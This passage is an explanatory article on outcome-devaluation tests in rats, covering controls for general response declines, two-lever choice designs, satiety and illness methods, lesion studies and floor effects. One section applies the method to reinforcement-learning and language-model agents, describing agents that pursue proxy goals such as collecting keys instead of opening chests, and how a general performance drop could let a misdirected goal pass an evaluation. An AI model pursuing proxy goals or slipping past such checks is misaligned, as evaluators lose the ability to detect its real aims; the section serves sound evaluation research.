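# Devaluing one of two outcomes: how choice tests separate a specific change in value from a general drop in responding

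## What a devaluation test asks, and why less responding is not yet an answer

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to find out why an animal performs a learned action. An experimenter trains the action with a reward, separately makes that reward unattractive, and then measures how much the animal still performs the action. In the simplest version, a rat learns to press a single lever for a single kind of food pellet. Later, with no lever in reach, the rat eats the same pellets, and the experimenter then injects it with lithium chloride, a salt that makes it sick. After several rounds, the rat stops eating the pellets, and when it gets the lever back, it presses less than before.

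A rat may press less after devaluation because it had been pressing to get those pellets and no longer wants them. But a rat that has recently been sick may be weak or wary and do less of everything. Experimenters sometimes devalue a food by letting the rat eat its fill instead, and then the rat may just be full. A weak or full rat would press less for any food, so its lower count of presses is no evidence about what it had learned about the lever and these pellets. A test with one lever and one food gives only one count, which fits both explanations.

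### Definitions, and the reason for testing without food

An outcome is the specific event that an action earns, such as a particular kind of pellet or a drop of sucrose solution, rather than food in general. Outcome devaluation makes an outcome worth less after the animal has learned the action that earns it. The order matters because a rat that disliked the pellets from the start would hardly have learned to press a lever for them.

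Researchers use the procedure to separate two kinds of action. An animal performs a goal-directed action because of the outcome it expects and what that outcome is worth to it now. A habit is triggered by a situation in which the action earned rewards before, whatever the outcome is worth now. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains that the rat has associated the response with its outcome in goal-directed action and with the surrounding situation in habit. A rat that presses out of habit will therefore keep pressing for a pellet that it would refuse if offered. Much of the interest in the distinction comes from medicine, where some researchers think that habits help explain drug dependence and compulsions. Bouton cites experiments in which drugs of abuse sped up the change from goal-directed action to habit, as measured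 by devaluation tests.

A fall in pressing is the sign of a goal-directed action, so a fall with another cause can mislead the experimenter. A global decline is a fall in responding for all outcomes, whichever one the experimenter devalued. On a single lever, a habit combined with a global decline looks the same as a goal-directed action.

The test takes place in extinction, which means that the lever is present but pressing it delivers nothing. If the pellets kept coming, the rat would press, get a pellet that now disgusts it, and learn during the test that this lever brings something nasty. A rat pressing purely out of habit could learn that too, and its pressing would also fall. Testing in extinction rules out this new learning about the pellets. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) explain in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* that the subject must then rely on what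 it learned in training about which action earns which outcome, and on how much it currently wants that outcome.

In extinction, when pressing no longer earns food, any animal gradually stops pressing, whether or not the food has been devalued. In an earlier study by Klossek and others, preschoolers had learned to touch a screen for cartoon clips, and many of them stopped almost at once when the clips stopped. Bouton reports that a lever-pressing habit also weakens when the experimenter tests the rat in a different box. Comparing a rat's pressing in the test with its own rate in training is therefore of little use, because the test itself causes part of the drop. The experimenter needs a comparison group of rats that have been through all the same things, except that the food they press for has kept its value.

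### Two groups with the same illness

A common control group receives the same pellets and the same injections, but on separate days, so that no aversion forms. Bouton's laboratory uses this design. It matches the two groups for sickness and for experience of the food, but only one group acquires an aversion, so a sceptic could still argue that rats with a new aversion are generally more subdued.

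Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, controlled for a general drop in responding. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, call the 1981 paper the first report of the devaluation effect. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and received a second food whatever they did. Adams and Dickinson then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in the other. Both groups had therefore acquired an aversion to a familiar food in the same way, but only one was averse to the food it had pressed for. That group pressed less in the extinction test.

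Suppose that both groups pressed the lever 20 times a minute at the end of training. In the test, the rats with an aversion to the free food press 14 times a minute, and the rats with an aversion to the earned food press 8 times. The first group's earned food is still good, so its drop of 6 comes from the illness, having an aversion at all, and being tested without reward. The second group's rate dropped by 12, and only the extra 6 can count as an effect of devaluing the earned food. If both groups had dropped to 8, the second group's fall would have been just as large, but there would have been no evidence that pressing depended on its outcome.

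The subtraction is valid only to the extent that the two aversions are equally strong. If the injections had produced a stronger aversion to the earned food, the group that pressed less might have done so only because the treatment affected it more. Adams and Dickinson checked for this with reacquisition tests, in which responding earns food again, and found that the two aversions were similar in strength.

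They also ran a second experiment that addressed another possible explanation. In the first experiment, the rats received the two foods on separate days, so only the earned food was associated with the days of pressing. A rat might have pressed less simply because it was less active in a setting associated with a food it was averse to. In the second experiment, the two foods alternated strictly within each session, so both were associated with the same setting. The group with an aversion to the earned food again pressed less.

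This is good evidence that pressing depended on the particular food it earned, but the evidence comes from comparing groups. Each rat had one lever and one rate of pressing, so no single rat shows the effect. In later designs, each animal has two actions for two outcomes and can serve as its own comparison.

### The opposite result, a year earlier

Experiments in 1980 had found the opposite. Rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets on a variable-interval schedule, which rewards the first press after an unpredictable interval. Lithium chloride then gave them an aversion to the sucrose, but this had no effect on their pressing in extinction. The rats had acquired the aversion, because they ate far less of the sucrose and pressed far less when pressing earned it again. In a second experiment, pressing earned sucrose in one of two distinct chambers and food pellets in the other. After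 acquiring an aversion to sucrose, the rats still pressed in the sucrose chamber during extinction, and their preference between the chambers did not shift.

By the definitions above, this result indicates a habit. It also shows why the test should be run without outcomes. If the experimenter had delivered sucrose during the test, pressing would have dropped steeply and the rats would have appeared goal-directed. These rats had also been ill, but the illness did not slow their pressing, so experimenters should check for a general drop in responding rather than assume one.

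Both results can be correct if rats are capable of both kinds of action and training conditions determine which one appears. A 1982 study by Adams supports this. As Klossek and colleagues describe it, some rats made 100 rewarded presses before devaluation and others made 500, and only the rats that made 100 pressed less in the extinction test. The reward schedule may matter too, since Bouton notes that habits develop faster when rewards depend on elapsed time than when they depend on the number of presses. It is harder to say which of these factors explains the difference between the 1980 and 1981 results.

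Responding may also fail to drop after devaluation for reasons other than habit. The devaluation may not have worked, so it matters that the 1980 rats also ate less sucrose. Or the subject may not know which action earns which outcome. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, discuss an experiment by Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for outcomes they knew to be worthless. These patients had also learned less about which response earned which outcome, and someone who lacks that knowledge can keep responding without a strong habit.

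### Why anyone would test an artificial agent this way

The question of what an action is for also arises with artificial agents that learn by reinforcement. Such an agent is a program that acts step by step in a simulated world, such as a maze. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible next action. A reward is a number that the designers attach to events they want, say 1 for opening a chest and 0 for everything else. During training, the agent acts many times, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The designers choose the reward but do not directly choose what the finished policy pursues, so it can pursue something other than the events they rewarded.

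*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained in mazes that held keys and chests. The agent picked up any key it reached, and opening a chest used up one key. Only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys worked well. Langosco and colleagues then moved the trained agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it headed for the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to pick those up.

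In their reading, the agent had learned to gather as many keys as possible and to visit chests sometimes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as one that calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations and very different behaviour in some new ones. The paper's analysis explains why training may fail to remove such a goal. If every best way of gathering keys in a maze is also a best way of opening chests, an agent that wants keys for themselves loses no reward, so the learning algorithm has nothing to correct.

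*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives a second example, in which an agent collects apples and can pick up shields. When a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. An agent trained on episodes of only 25 steps later collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had met situations with no monsters left, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent. The short episodes seem to have given the 25-step agent little chance to learn that a shield can stop being useful.

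In both examples the agent faces a changed situation, and the evaluator has to guess its aim from what it does there. A devaluation test is more direct. The evaluator keeps the maze the same, makes the chests worthless, and sees whether the agent still collects keys. Schulz and Scheuber describe two ways to devalue an outcome for a language-model agent. The evaluator can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The test that follows gives no feedback, for the same reason that the rat gets no pellets. If the agent keeps collecting keys, it is not doing so for the chests. It may want the keys themselves, or pick them up out of habit whenever one is in view. If it collects fewer keys, they seem to have been only a means.

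That last inference is open to the same objection as the single lever. Suppose an agent pursues keys for their own sake and collects 10 in an episode. The phase that devalues the chests might also make the agent slower and more erratic, for example by changing the size of rewards or the randomness of the policy, so that it now collects 5. An evaluator who attributes this drop to the chests' lower value will wrongly conclude that the agent wanted keys only for opening chests. The same mistake with a rat would misclassify a habit, but with an agent intended for use, it lets a misdirected goal pass a check meant to catch it.

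Schulz and Scheuber say that after any change to a machine's network, a study has to rule out general damage, among other explanations. They suggest comparing the changed machine with an unchanged one on abilities unrelated to the change. For the key collector, the maze might also hold coins that earn their own reward. If the agent picks up half as many coins as before and half as many keys, the drop in key collecting is no evidence that it wanted the keys for the chests.

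## Running the test with rats: two levers, two foods, one food devalued

Suppose a rat has learned two actions for two different foods, and an experimenter makes one of the foods unattractive. Sickness or fullness should slow both actions, whereas a loss of interest in that food should slow only the action that earned it. Colwill and Rescorla ran this test in *Postconditioning devaluation of a reinforcer affects instrumental responding* (1985). According to the summary in *Transfer of Stimulus Control across Instrumental Responses is attenuated by Extinction* (Gámez and Rosas, 2005), the rats learned one response for food pellets and another for sucrose. Colwill and Rescorla then paired one of these foods with lithium chloride, and the rats made fewer of the responses that had earned it.

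The rats did not stop making that response entirely. Gámez and Rosas suggest that other associations also contribute to it, such as one between the situation and the response, which would make it partly a habit.

Rescorla (1990), in *Instrumental responses become associated with reinforcers that differ in one feature*, modelled an experiment on this one but used two outcomes that hardly differed. Sixteen thirsty rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain for water. One action earned slightly bitter water and the other earned slightly sour water. Rescorla let the rats drink one kind before an injection of lithium chloride and the other kind on a day without an injection. By the third round, every rat stopped drinking the first kind after a single lick but still drank all of the second.

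At the end of training, half of the rats' responses were for the taste that Rescorla was about to devalue. In a ten-minute test with both the lever and the chain present and no water, that share fell to 34 percent.

The difference was smaller than in 1985. Rescorla suggests that some of the aversion spread from one kind of water to the other because the two were so similar. For a clear result, the experimenter needs two foods that the rat likes about equally and can easily tell apart.

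### Training each lever with its own food

An experiment published in 2001, on how damage to one part of the brain affects these choices, illustrates the steps. A restricted diet kept its 24 female rats at about 85 percent of their normal weight so that they would work for food. In the first two sessions, the rats learned where to find the food as pellets and sucrose solution arrived at random times, with both levers out of reach.

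After that, each rat had two half-hour sessions a day, at least an hour apart, one with only the left lever and the other with only the right. One lever always earned pellets and the other sucrose. With a single lever and a single food in each session, a rat can learn which lever earns which food. A rat that had not learned this would have no reason to prefer either lever after one food lost its value.

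On the first day of lever training, every press earned food. Over the next nine days, the chance of a press earning food fell from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10 and then to 1 in 20, with three days at each level. The rats pressed faster as the chance fell, which left plenty of presses to count in the test. Bouton noted that tying rewards to the number of presses also makes a habit less likely.

For half of the rats, the left lever earned pellets and the right lever earned sucrose. The other half had the opposite arrangement. Within each half, some rats had pellets devalued first and others had sucrose devalued first, which gives four combinations:

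| Left lever earns | Right lever earns | Food devalued first | Lever expected to fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pellets | Sucrose | Pellets | Left |
| Pellets | Sucrose | Sucrose | Right |
| Sucrose | Pellets | Pellets | Right |
| Sucrose | Pellets | Sucrose | Left |

Suppose instead that every rat earned pellets on the left and had pellets devalued. If the rats then favoured the right lever, they might have lost interest in pellets, but they might also have found the right lever easier to press. When half of the rats are expected to favour the left lever and half the right, one lever being easier to press cannot produce the expected result on average.

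The foods need the same balancing because devaluation can work better on one food than on another. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, illness gave rats a stronger aversion to sucrose solution than to grain pellets. *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* avoided comparing a liquid with a solid by using two liquids, sucrose and maltodextrin (a carbohydrate made from starch).

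Rats should also perform the two actions about equally often before one food is devalued. If a rat already pressed one lever half as often as the other, a lower count on that lever in the test would be weak evidence that devaluation had an effect. In the 2001 experiment, the rats pressed about equally fast for pellets and for sucrose. Individual rats can still have strong preferences, which made the result harder to detect in Rescorla's 1990 experiment. The difference between the two response rates in the test was not statistically significant, but the change in the rats' preferences since training was (p < 0.01).

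### Devaluing one food, testing, and repeating with the other

On the day of the test, each rat spent an hour in its home cage with unlimited access to one food, either a bowl of pellets or a bottle of sucrose solution. An animal that eats its fill of one food loses its appetite for that food while other foods stay attractive, an effect called sensory-specific satiety. The rat then went straight to the test chamber, where both levers were available for ten minutes but pressing them delivered no food.

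Some experimenters keep the test to five minutes, as in *Junk Food Exposure Disrupts Selection of Food-Seeking Actions in Rats*. Once a rat has stopped pressing both levers, there are no presses left to compare. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, the rats had a five-minute extinction test without food, followed by 15 minutes in which pressing the levers delivered food again.

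After the first test, the rats in the 2001 experiment had a day of ordinary training to restore their pressing. The next day, the experimenters repeated the test with the other food devalued. Each rat therefore took one test in which it should press the left lever less and one in which it should press the right lever less.

Repeating the test with the other food devalued cancels out a rat's preference for one lever. A rat that prefers the left lever might press it 60 times in a test and the right lever 40 times when both foods are attractive. If devaluing a food halves the presses on its lever, the rat presses left 30 times and right 40 times when the left lever's food is devalued, and the effect looks small. When the right lever's food is devalued, it presses left 60 times and right 20 times, and the effect looks very large. Averaged over the two tests, the rat makes 50 presses for the food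 that is still good and 25 for the devalued one.

The experimenter also needs to check that only the intended food lost its value. The simplest way is to offer the rat both foods after the test, with no lever to press, and weigh how much of each it eats. If the rat eats little of the food it has just filled up on but plenty of the other, the devaluation was specific to that food. If it eats little of either, the devaluation has spread to both foods, and we would expect the rat to press both levers less even if it presses only to get the food.

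### Making the rat ill or letting it eat its fill

Devaluing a food by pairing it with illness takes much longer than an hour. Rescorla (1996), in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments*, used five two-day cycles. The rat received one food followed by an injection of lithium chloride on the first day, and the other food without an injection on the second. The lever and the chain were absent throughout, so the rat could not associate the illness with using them. In the last cycle, rats averse to pellets left an average of 4.3 out of 5 pellets uneaten, while rats averse to sucrose ate all 5 pellets.

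The effect of illness can therefore be highly specific, but what a rat has learned may change in ten days. Rescorla had tried to weaken some of his rats' learning before the devaluation began, and he worried that it might recover before the test. He checked by training other actions in the same rats, and found that the earlier learning about those actions was still far from fully recovered at the test.

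The two methods also differ in how long the devaluation lasts. According to *Sex-biased effects of outcome devaluation by sensory-specific satiety on Pavlovian-conditioned behavior*, a taste aversion tends to be semi-permanent, while satiety is temporary. A rat sated on one food can therefore be sated on the other and tested again a day or two later. After illness, the first food is still repellent then, so the experimenter has to rely more on balancing the foods and levers between rats.

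Satiety has its own drawback because it makes rats less hungry in general. The same study trained rats to expect sucrose after a tone. They responded slightly less to the tone even after filling up on maltodextrin instead of sucrose, and the researchers suggest that satiety may have lowered the rats' general motivation.

A 2016 study measured how long the effect of satiety lasts. Rats learned to press two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sugar pellets, and then ate their fill of one kind for an hour in a separate cage. Eight rats took the choice test immediately, eight waited two hours, and eight waited five hours. Rats in the first two groups clearly favoured the lever for the food they had not just eaten. In the five-hour group, the difference between the levers was not statistically significant. When the experimenters then offered both foods freely, all three groups still ate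 less of the food they had filled up on.

The groups had been tested at different times of day, so the researchers ran a second experiment with all tests at the same time and got similar results. After five hours, the preference was probably still present but weaker. The gap between the levers was about 0.8 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second, compared with 2 to 3 at the shorter delays, and the smaller gaps are easy to miss with eight rats. In both experiments, the rats that had waited five hours also pressed more in total across the two levers, presumably because they were getting hungry again.

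Where the rats ate also mattered. In a third experiment, every rat waited five hours. Rats that had eaten their fill in the test chamber favoured the lever for the other food, but those that had eaten in a different cage showed no reliable preference. The researchers think that by then a rat remembers the food as both attractive and unattractive, and that returning to the training chamber brings back the attractive memory unless the rat has also been sated there. With a wait of up to two hours, the effect of satiety carried over from one cage to the other. The rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* acquired a taste aversion in the home cage and also ate less of the food in the test chamber, so an aversion can carry over too.

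### Whether the rat must taste the food again

After a single illness, a rat may not know that it will dislike the food until it tastes it again. Balleine and colleagues review a dispute over this. In 1991 and 1992, Balleine and Dickinson reported experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in one session and became ill once afterwards. Some rats then tasted the sucrose again and pressed less in a later test without sucrose. Rats that had not tasted it again pressed as much as rats whose illness came too late to cause an aversion.

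Balleine and Dickinson concluded that one illness is enough to make the sucrose unpleasant to the rat, but that the rat has to discover this by drinking some before the lower value can affect its pressing. They call this discovery incentive learning.

Rescorla found otherwise in 1992 and 1994. His hungry rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain, one for pellets and the other for sucrose. He then paired one food with illness once and did not let the rats taste it again. In the choice test, they still made fewer of the responses that had earned that food.

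Balleine and colleagues propose that the difference depends on how close the action is to the food. In Balleine and Dickinson's chambers, a rat had to press the lever and then push a panel to reach the sucrose. The illness reduced panel pushing, but not lever pressing, even when the rats had not tasted the sucrose again. Rescorla's chambers had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last step before the food.

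To test this, Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence to earn sucrose. Some pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and others did the reverse. Eight rats received a lithium chloride injection right after the session with sucrose, and eight received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sucrose. The next day, in a test without sucrose, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others but the first action just as often.

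In a second experiment, all 16 rats had the injection right away, and half of them tasted sucrose again before the test. These rats performed the initial action less often than rats that had tasted only water, but the final action was about equally rare in both groups. The results fit the proposal well, although it is less clear why distance from the food should matter. One explanation Balleine and colleagues offer is that the sight of the last lever or chain excites the rat because it is so closely associated with food, and that illness removes this excitement even if the rat does not taste the food again.

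The dispute matters less for the usual choice test, because the rat tastes the food after its value has begun to fall. A rat made ill over several cycles tastes the food again at the start of each new one, and a rat that eats its fill tastes the food while its appetite for it is falling. But an experimenter who makes the rat ill only once should let it taste the food again before the test. Otherwise a goal-directed rat may keep pressing the lever, and the experimenter may mistake this for a habit.

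### Rats that pressed less on both levers

The 2001 experiment tested how rats use the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, when they make such choices. The region has an inner part, the core, and an outer part, the shell. Before training, researchers injected a toxin that destroyed cells in the core of seven rats and in the shell of nine. Another eight rats had a sham operation, which was similar but without the toxin.

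In the choice test, the sham-lesioned and shell-lesioned rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten than on the other lever. The core-lesioned rats pressed little on either. The table gives the F statistic for the difference between the two levers in each group, which compares the size of that difference with the ordinary variation in the data. A value below 1 is no evidence of a real difference. The last column comes from a follow-up test in which the levers delivered food.

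| Group | Rats | Levers compared, no food delivered | Levers compared, food delivered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sham | 8 | F = 24.6, p < 0.01 | F = 9.4, p < 0.01 |
| Shell lesion | 9 | F = 13.2, p < 0.01 | F = 6.2, p < 0.05 |
| Core lesion | 7 | F < 1 | F < 1 |

With only seven core-lesioned rats, failing to find a difference would be weak evidence by itself. But the researchers also compared the groups directly and found that devaluation affected them differently (F = 4.8, p < 0.05).

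The core-lesioned rats had pressed more slowly than the others in training, so they might have been sluggish. The researchers point out that these rats pressed much less after the hour of eating than at the end of training, and returned to reasonable rates when training resumed. Some of the drop must have come from testing without food, which reduces pressing in any rat.

The core-lesioned rats might instead have been unable to remember the two foods when neither was present. If they had confused pellets with sucrose in memory, losing their appetite for one would have lowered pressing for both. The follow-up test with food addressed this possibility, because the rats no longer had to remember what each lever earned. The core-lesioned rats still showed no preference and pressed very little on either lever.

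The researchers next examined whether these rats knew which lever earned which food. They kept rewarding one press in 20 on each lever but also delivered one of the foods for free. In every second without a press, this food arrived with the same one-in-20 chance as after a press, so the rat gained nothing by pressing for it. Over eight days, all three groups came to press less on the lever for the free food than on the other lever. The difference remained in a ten-minute choice test without food (F = 20.7, p < 0.01), and its size did not differ reliably between the groups.

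To respond this way, a rat has to tell pellets from sucrose and know which lever earns which food. The result also weakens the idea that the core-lesioned rats pressed too little for any preference to show, because they pressed less than the others here too and still showed one.

In the last experiment, the rats heard a tone and a burst of noise, one followed by pellets and the other by sucrose. Rats with a sham operation later pressed a lever more during the sound that had signalled the food earned by that lever, but shell-lesioned rats did not. The researchers report that core-lesioned rats also showed this effect, with F = 3.3 and p < 0.05. With this number of rats, however, F has to exceed about 4.35 to reach p < 0.05 in the usual analysis, so the evidence for the core-lesioned rats is weaker than it looks.

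The researchers concluded that rats need the core to let the current value of each food guide their choice between actions, but not to learn which action earns which food. The test with free food supports the second half well. The first half assumes that an hour of eating one food put core-lesioned rats off that food alone, and the researchers did not check this by letting the rats choose freely between the foods afterwards. If eating pellets also put these rats off sucrose, they would have pressed less on both levers even if they took full account of each food's value.

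Fresno, Parkes and colleagues (2019), in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, included the missing check. They studied the connection between the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and a small part of the thalamus, deeper in the brain. In ten rats, they damaged one area on one side of the brain and the other area on the opposite side, which interrupts the connection on both sides. In nine control rats, they damaged both areas on the same side, which leaves the connection on the other side intact. Both groups passed an ordinary choice test after satiety. The researchers then swapped the foods between the levers, trained the rats for five more sessions, and tested them again.

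This time, only the control rats favoured the lever for the food that was still attractive. The other rats pressed both levers less. Right after the test, Fresno and colleagues offered the rats both foods, and those that had pressed both levers less ate far more of the food they had not just filled up on (F = 117.3, p < 0.0001). They still wanted one food much more than the other, so a general loss of appetite does not explain their pressing. Nor had they missed the swap, or they would have favoured the lever that used to earn the attractive food. Fresno and colleagues suggest that these rats could not keep the old and new pairings of levers and foods apart, or had not finished learning the new ones.

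## Reading the result: which patterns show a specific change and which do not

A rat that has just eaten its fill of pellets in another cage has had no chance to learn that the pellet lever now earns something it does not want. To press that lever less than the other in the choice test, it has to combine what it learned in training about which lever earns pellets with its current lack of appetite for them.

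Fullness and illness are not tied to one lever, so they should reduce pressing on both by about the same proportion. A drop in pressing for the devalued food, relative to pressing for the other food, is therefore called outcome-specific sensitivity. In one of Fresno and colleagues' experiments, one group of rats ate an average of 9.9 grams before the test and another group ate 5.5 grams. The first group was probably fuller, but both groups clearly favoured the lever for the food that had not been devalued, and the strength of this preference did not differ reliably between them.

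After satiety, the cause of the preference is not entirely clear. *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* proposes that eating one food for an hour also makes its taste and smell temporarily harder to bring to mind. A rat might then neglect the pellet lever because the lever no longer reminds it of pellets, even if it would still like some. But this could happen only if the rat had connected that lever with pellets, so the preference is still good evidence that it knows which action earns which food.

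### Four possible results

Suppose a hungry rat makes 50 presses on each lever in a test without food. The experimenter retrains the rat, devalues the pellets and repeats the test. The table gives four possible results.

| Result | Pellet lever | Sucrose lever | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the pellet lever falls | 25 | 50 | Outcome-specific sensitivity |
| Both fall, the pellet lever further | 15 | 30 | Outcome-specific sensitivity and a global decline |
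| Both fall equally | 25 | 25 | A global decline, with no evidence of specific sensitivity |
| Neither falls | 50 | 50 | A habit, if the devaluation worked and the rat knows which lever earns which food |

The experimenter needs the first test to tell some of these results apart. Pressing drops in any test without food, so a count of 25 on each lever could mean that devaluation reduced pressing on both levers or on neither. A preference for the sucrose lever is informative even without the first test, as long as the experimenter balanced the levers and foods across rats.

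A rat may also favour the sucrose lever because sucrose has become more attractive. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let eight rats choose between pellets and sucrose solution after filling up on one of them. They measured dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain whose release rises when an animal expects a reward. After a meal of pellets, the signal for sucrose triggered more dopamine than it did when the rats were hungry. The researchers conclude that sucrose had gained value, perhaps because dry pellets make a rat thirsty. After a meal of sucrose, the signal for pellets showed no reliable rise. To favour sucrose for this reason, a rat still needs to know which lever earns it, but the preference overstates how much value the pellets have lost.

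Satiety often lowers pressing on both levers, and lowers it further on the lever for the food the rat has eaten. Sommer, Münster and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Motivational Downshifts on Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Rats*, show this in 23 rats that had learned to press one lever for pellets and another for sucrose. The rats had also learned that one sound signalled pellets and another sucrose, and both sounds came on during the tests. After eating one food for 40 minutes, the rats pressed less for both foods than they had when hungry, and least for the one they had just eaten.

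The rats' visits to the food cup show roughly how large the two effects were. When hungry, the rats averaged about 19 visits a minute during each sound. After the meal, they made 10.0 visits a minute during the sound for the food they had not eaten and 7.4 during the sound for the food they had eaten. The drop from about 19 to 10.0, nearly half, is general, and the further drop to 7.4 is specific to the food they had eaten. The hungry test always came first, so repeated testing might account for some of the general drop. Sommer and colleagues think this unlikely, because pressing did not differ reliably between the two later tests.

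They then gave the same rats unlimited laboratory chow for 24 hours. Neither lever had delivered chow, so the rats had no reason to favour either one. When each lever's own sound was playing, pressing on the two levers fell by similar amounts. The same rats, pressing the same levers, therefore showed a specific effect after eating one of the earned foods and only a general effect after eating chow.

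If the rat presses both levers less, and by the same amount, after the experimenter devalues only one food, the result is harder to interpret. The rat may be pressing out of habit, and pressing less because it is full. It may not know which lever earns which food. Or it may know this but be unable to use the knowledge, as the researchers concluded about the rats with damage to the accumbens core. The experimenter needs further tests to distinguish between these explanations.

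If pressing falls on neither lever, the experimenter first has to check that the devaluation worked. *Stimulus control of habits* includes such a check. Rats had learned which of two levers to press when a particular signal was on. One group then acquired an aversion to sucrose pellets, while a control group received harmless salt-water injections. In a test without food, both groups pressed the correct lever about equally often. When pressing earned food again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the control group (p < 0.001). Because they did dislike the pellets, a failed devaluation cannot explain why they had kept pressing in the earlier test, and habit is the more likely explanation.

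### Too few presses to show a preference

A rat that has almost stopped pressing cannot show much preference. Suppose that devaluing pellets halves the presses on the pellet lever, so that a rat makes 40 presses for sucrose and 20 for pellets. If the rat chose between the levers at random on each press, it would make 40 or more of the 60 presses on the sucrose lever in fewer than 1 in 100 tests. Now suppose that fullness also cuts all pressing by 95 percent. The rat makes 2 presses for sucrose and 1 for pellets, which is the same preference, but a rat choosing at random would favour the sucrose lever in half of all tests with three presses. Psychologists call this a floor effect because the counts are too close to zero to fall much further.

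*Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* reports a preference that disappeared when pressing was low and returned when pressing rose. Sixteen rats filled up on one of two sweet liquids and then could press a lever for each liquid, without reward. Over the first nine minutes, they pressed less on the lever for the liquid they had just drunk (p < 0.001). The experimenters deliberately let pressing decline, and once it was low, there was no detectable difference between the levers (p = 0.705). When they then played sounds that the rats had learned to associate with food, pressing rose again, and it rose more on the lever for the other liquid (p = 0.001). A test limited to the period of low pressing would have missed a preference that the rats evidently had.

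In *Orbital Frontal Cortex Projections to Secondary Motor Cortex Mediate Exploitation*, mice pressed a novel lever less than one they had trained on, and the researchers worried that a floor effect might hide an effect of devaluation on the novel lever. They checked whether mice that pressed less in the test also showed a smaller effect of devaluation, and found no correlation. This is only weak evidence against a floor effect, because the regressions they report in full used 11 mice, and with that few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.6 to be statistically significant.

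### When the two foods are too alike

Devaluing one food can also make a similar food less attractive, as Rescorla suspected with his bitter and sour water. If the aversion spreads completely to the other food, pressing falls equally on both levers, even in a goal-directed rat. If it spreads partly, pressing falls on both levers but falls further on the one for the devalued food, which looks just like a specific effect combined with fullness.

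*Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer* (Lingawi, Berman and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment whose result could reflect either a specific change in value or a general drop in responding. Twenty-four rats learned to press a single lever for one of three kinds of pellet: grain, purified or chocolate-flavoured. Before the test, eight rats ate their fill of a second kind, which a sound had signalled in earlier sessions. Eight ate their fill of the third kind, which had not been used in training, and eight had no meal. Both groups that had eaten pressed less than the group that had not, although neither had filled up on the pellet that the lever earned.

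Fullness is the obvious explanation, but the pellets were similar enough that some loss of appetite might have spread from one kind to another. Lingawi and colleagues later let the rats fill up on one kind and then offered them that kind and another. The rats ate more of the other kind, so they could tell the pellets apart and the loss of appetite was at least partly specific. The other kind may still have lost some value. A full rat eats less of everything, so a test of eating cannot easily separate fullness from a loss of appetite that spread between similar pellets.

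Feeding the rat a third food that resembles neither of the earned foods would help show whether it presses less for sucrose because it is full or because the devaluation of the pellets has spread to the sucrose. If the rat presses the sucrose lever about as little after the third food as after a similar-sized meal of pellets, fullness is enough to explain the drop. If it presses less after the pellets than after the third food, some of the devaluation has probably spread. Experimenters can also make spread less likely by giving the two outcomes distinct flavours. In the experiments with two sweet liquids, the researchers did this by adding lemon juice to the sucrose and peppermint to the maltodextrin.

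### Hunger and thirst affect pressing in several ways

Motivation can change how much a rat presses a lever even when the food it earns is worth as much as before. In *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior*, Niv, Dayan and Joel separate three possible influences of a change in hunger or thirst. It can alter the value of the particular outcome. It can alter general drive, or how inclined the rat is to do anything at all. It can also weaken a habit, because the rat is no longer in the state it was in during training, which had become part of what triggered the habit. Psychologists call this last influence generalization decrement.

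The table shows how each influence should affect pressing when a rat's state changes between training and test. Sucrose solution is useful to both hungry and thirsty rats, but dry pellets do not relieve thirst.

| Influence | Hungry to full | Full to thirsty | Hungry to thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the outcome | Falls | Rises for solution, unchanged for pellets | Unchanged for solution, falls for pellets |
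| General drive | Falls | Rises | Unclear |
| Generalization decrement | Falls | Falls | Falls |

All three predict that a hungry rat will press less once it is full, so a drop in pressing after a meal is poor evidence for any one of them. Niv and colleagues therefore used thirst instead. They trained rats on one lever for fifteen sessions, with rewards that depended on elapsed time, a routine meant to produce a habit.

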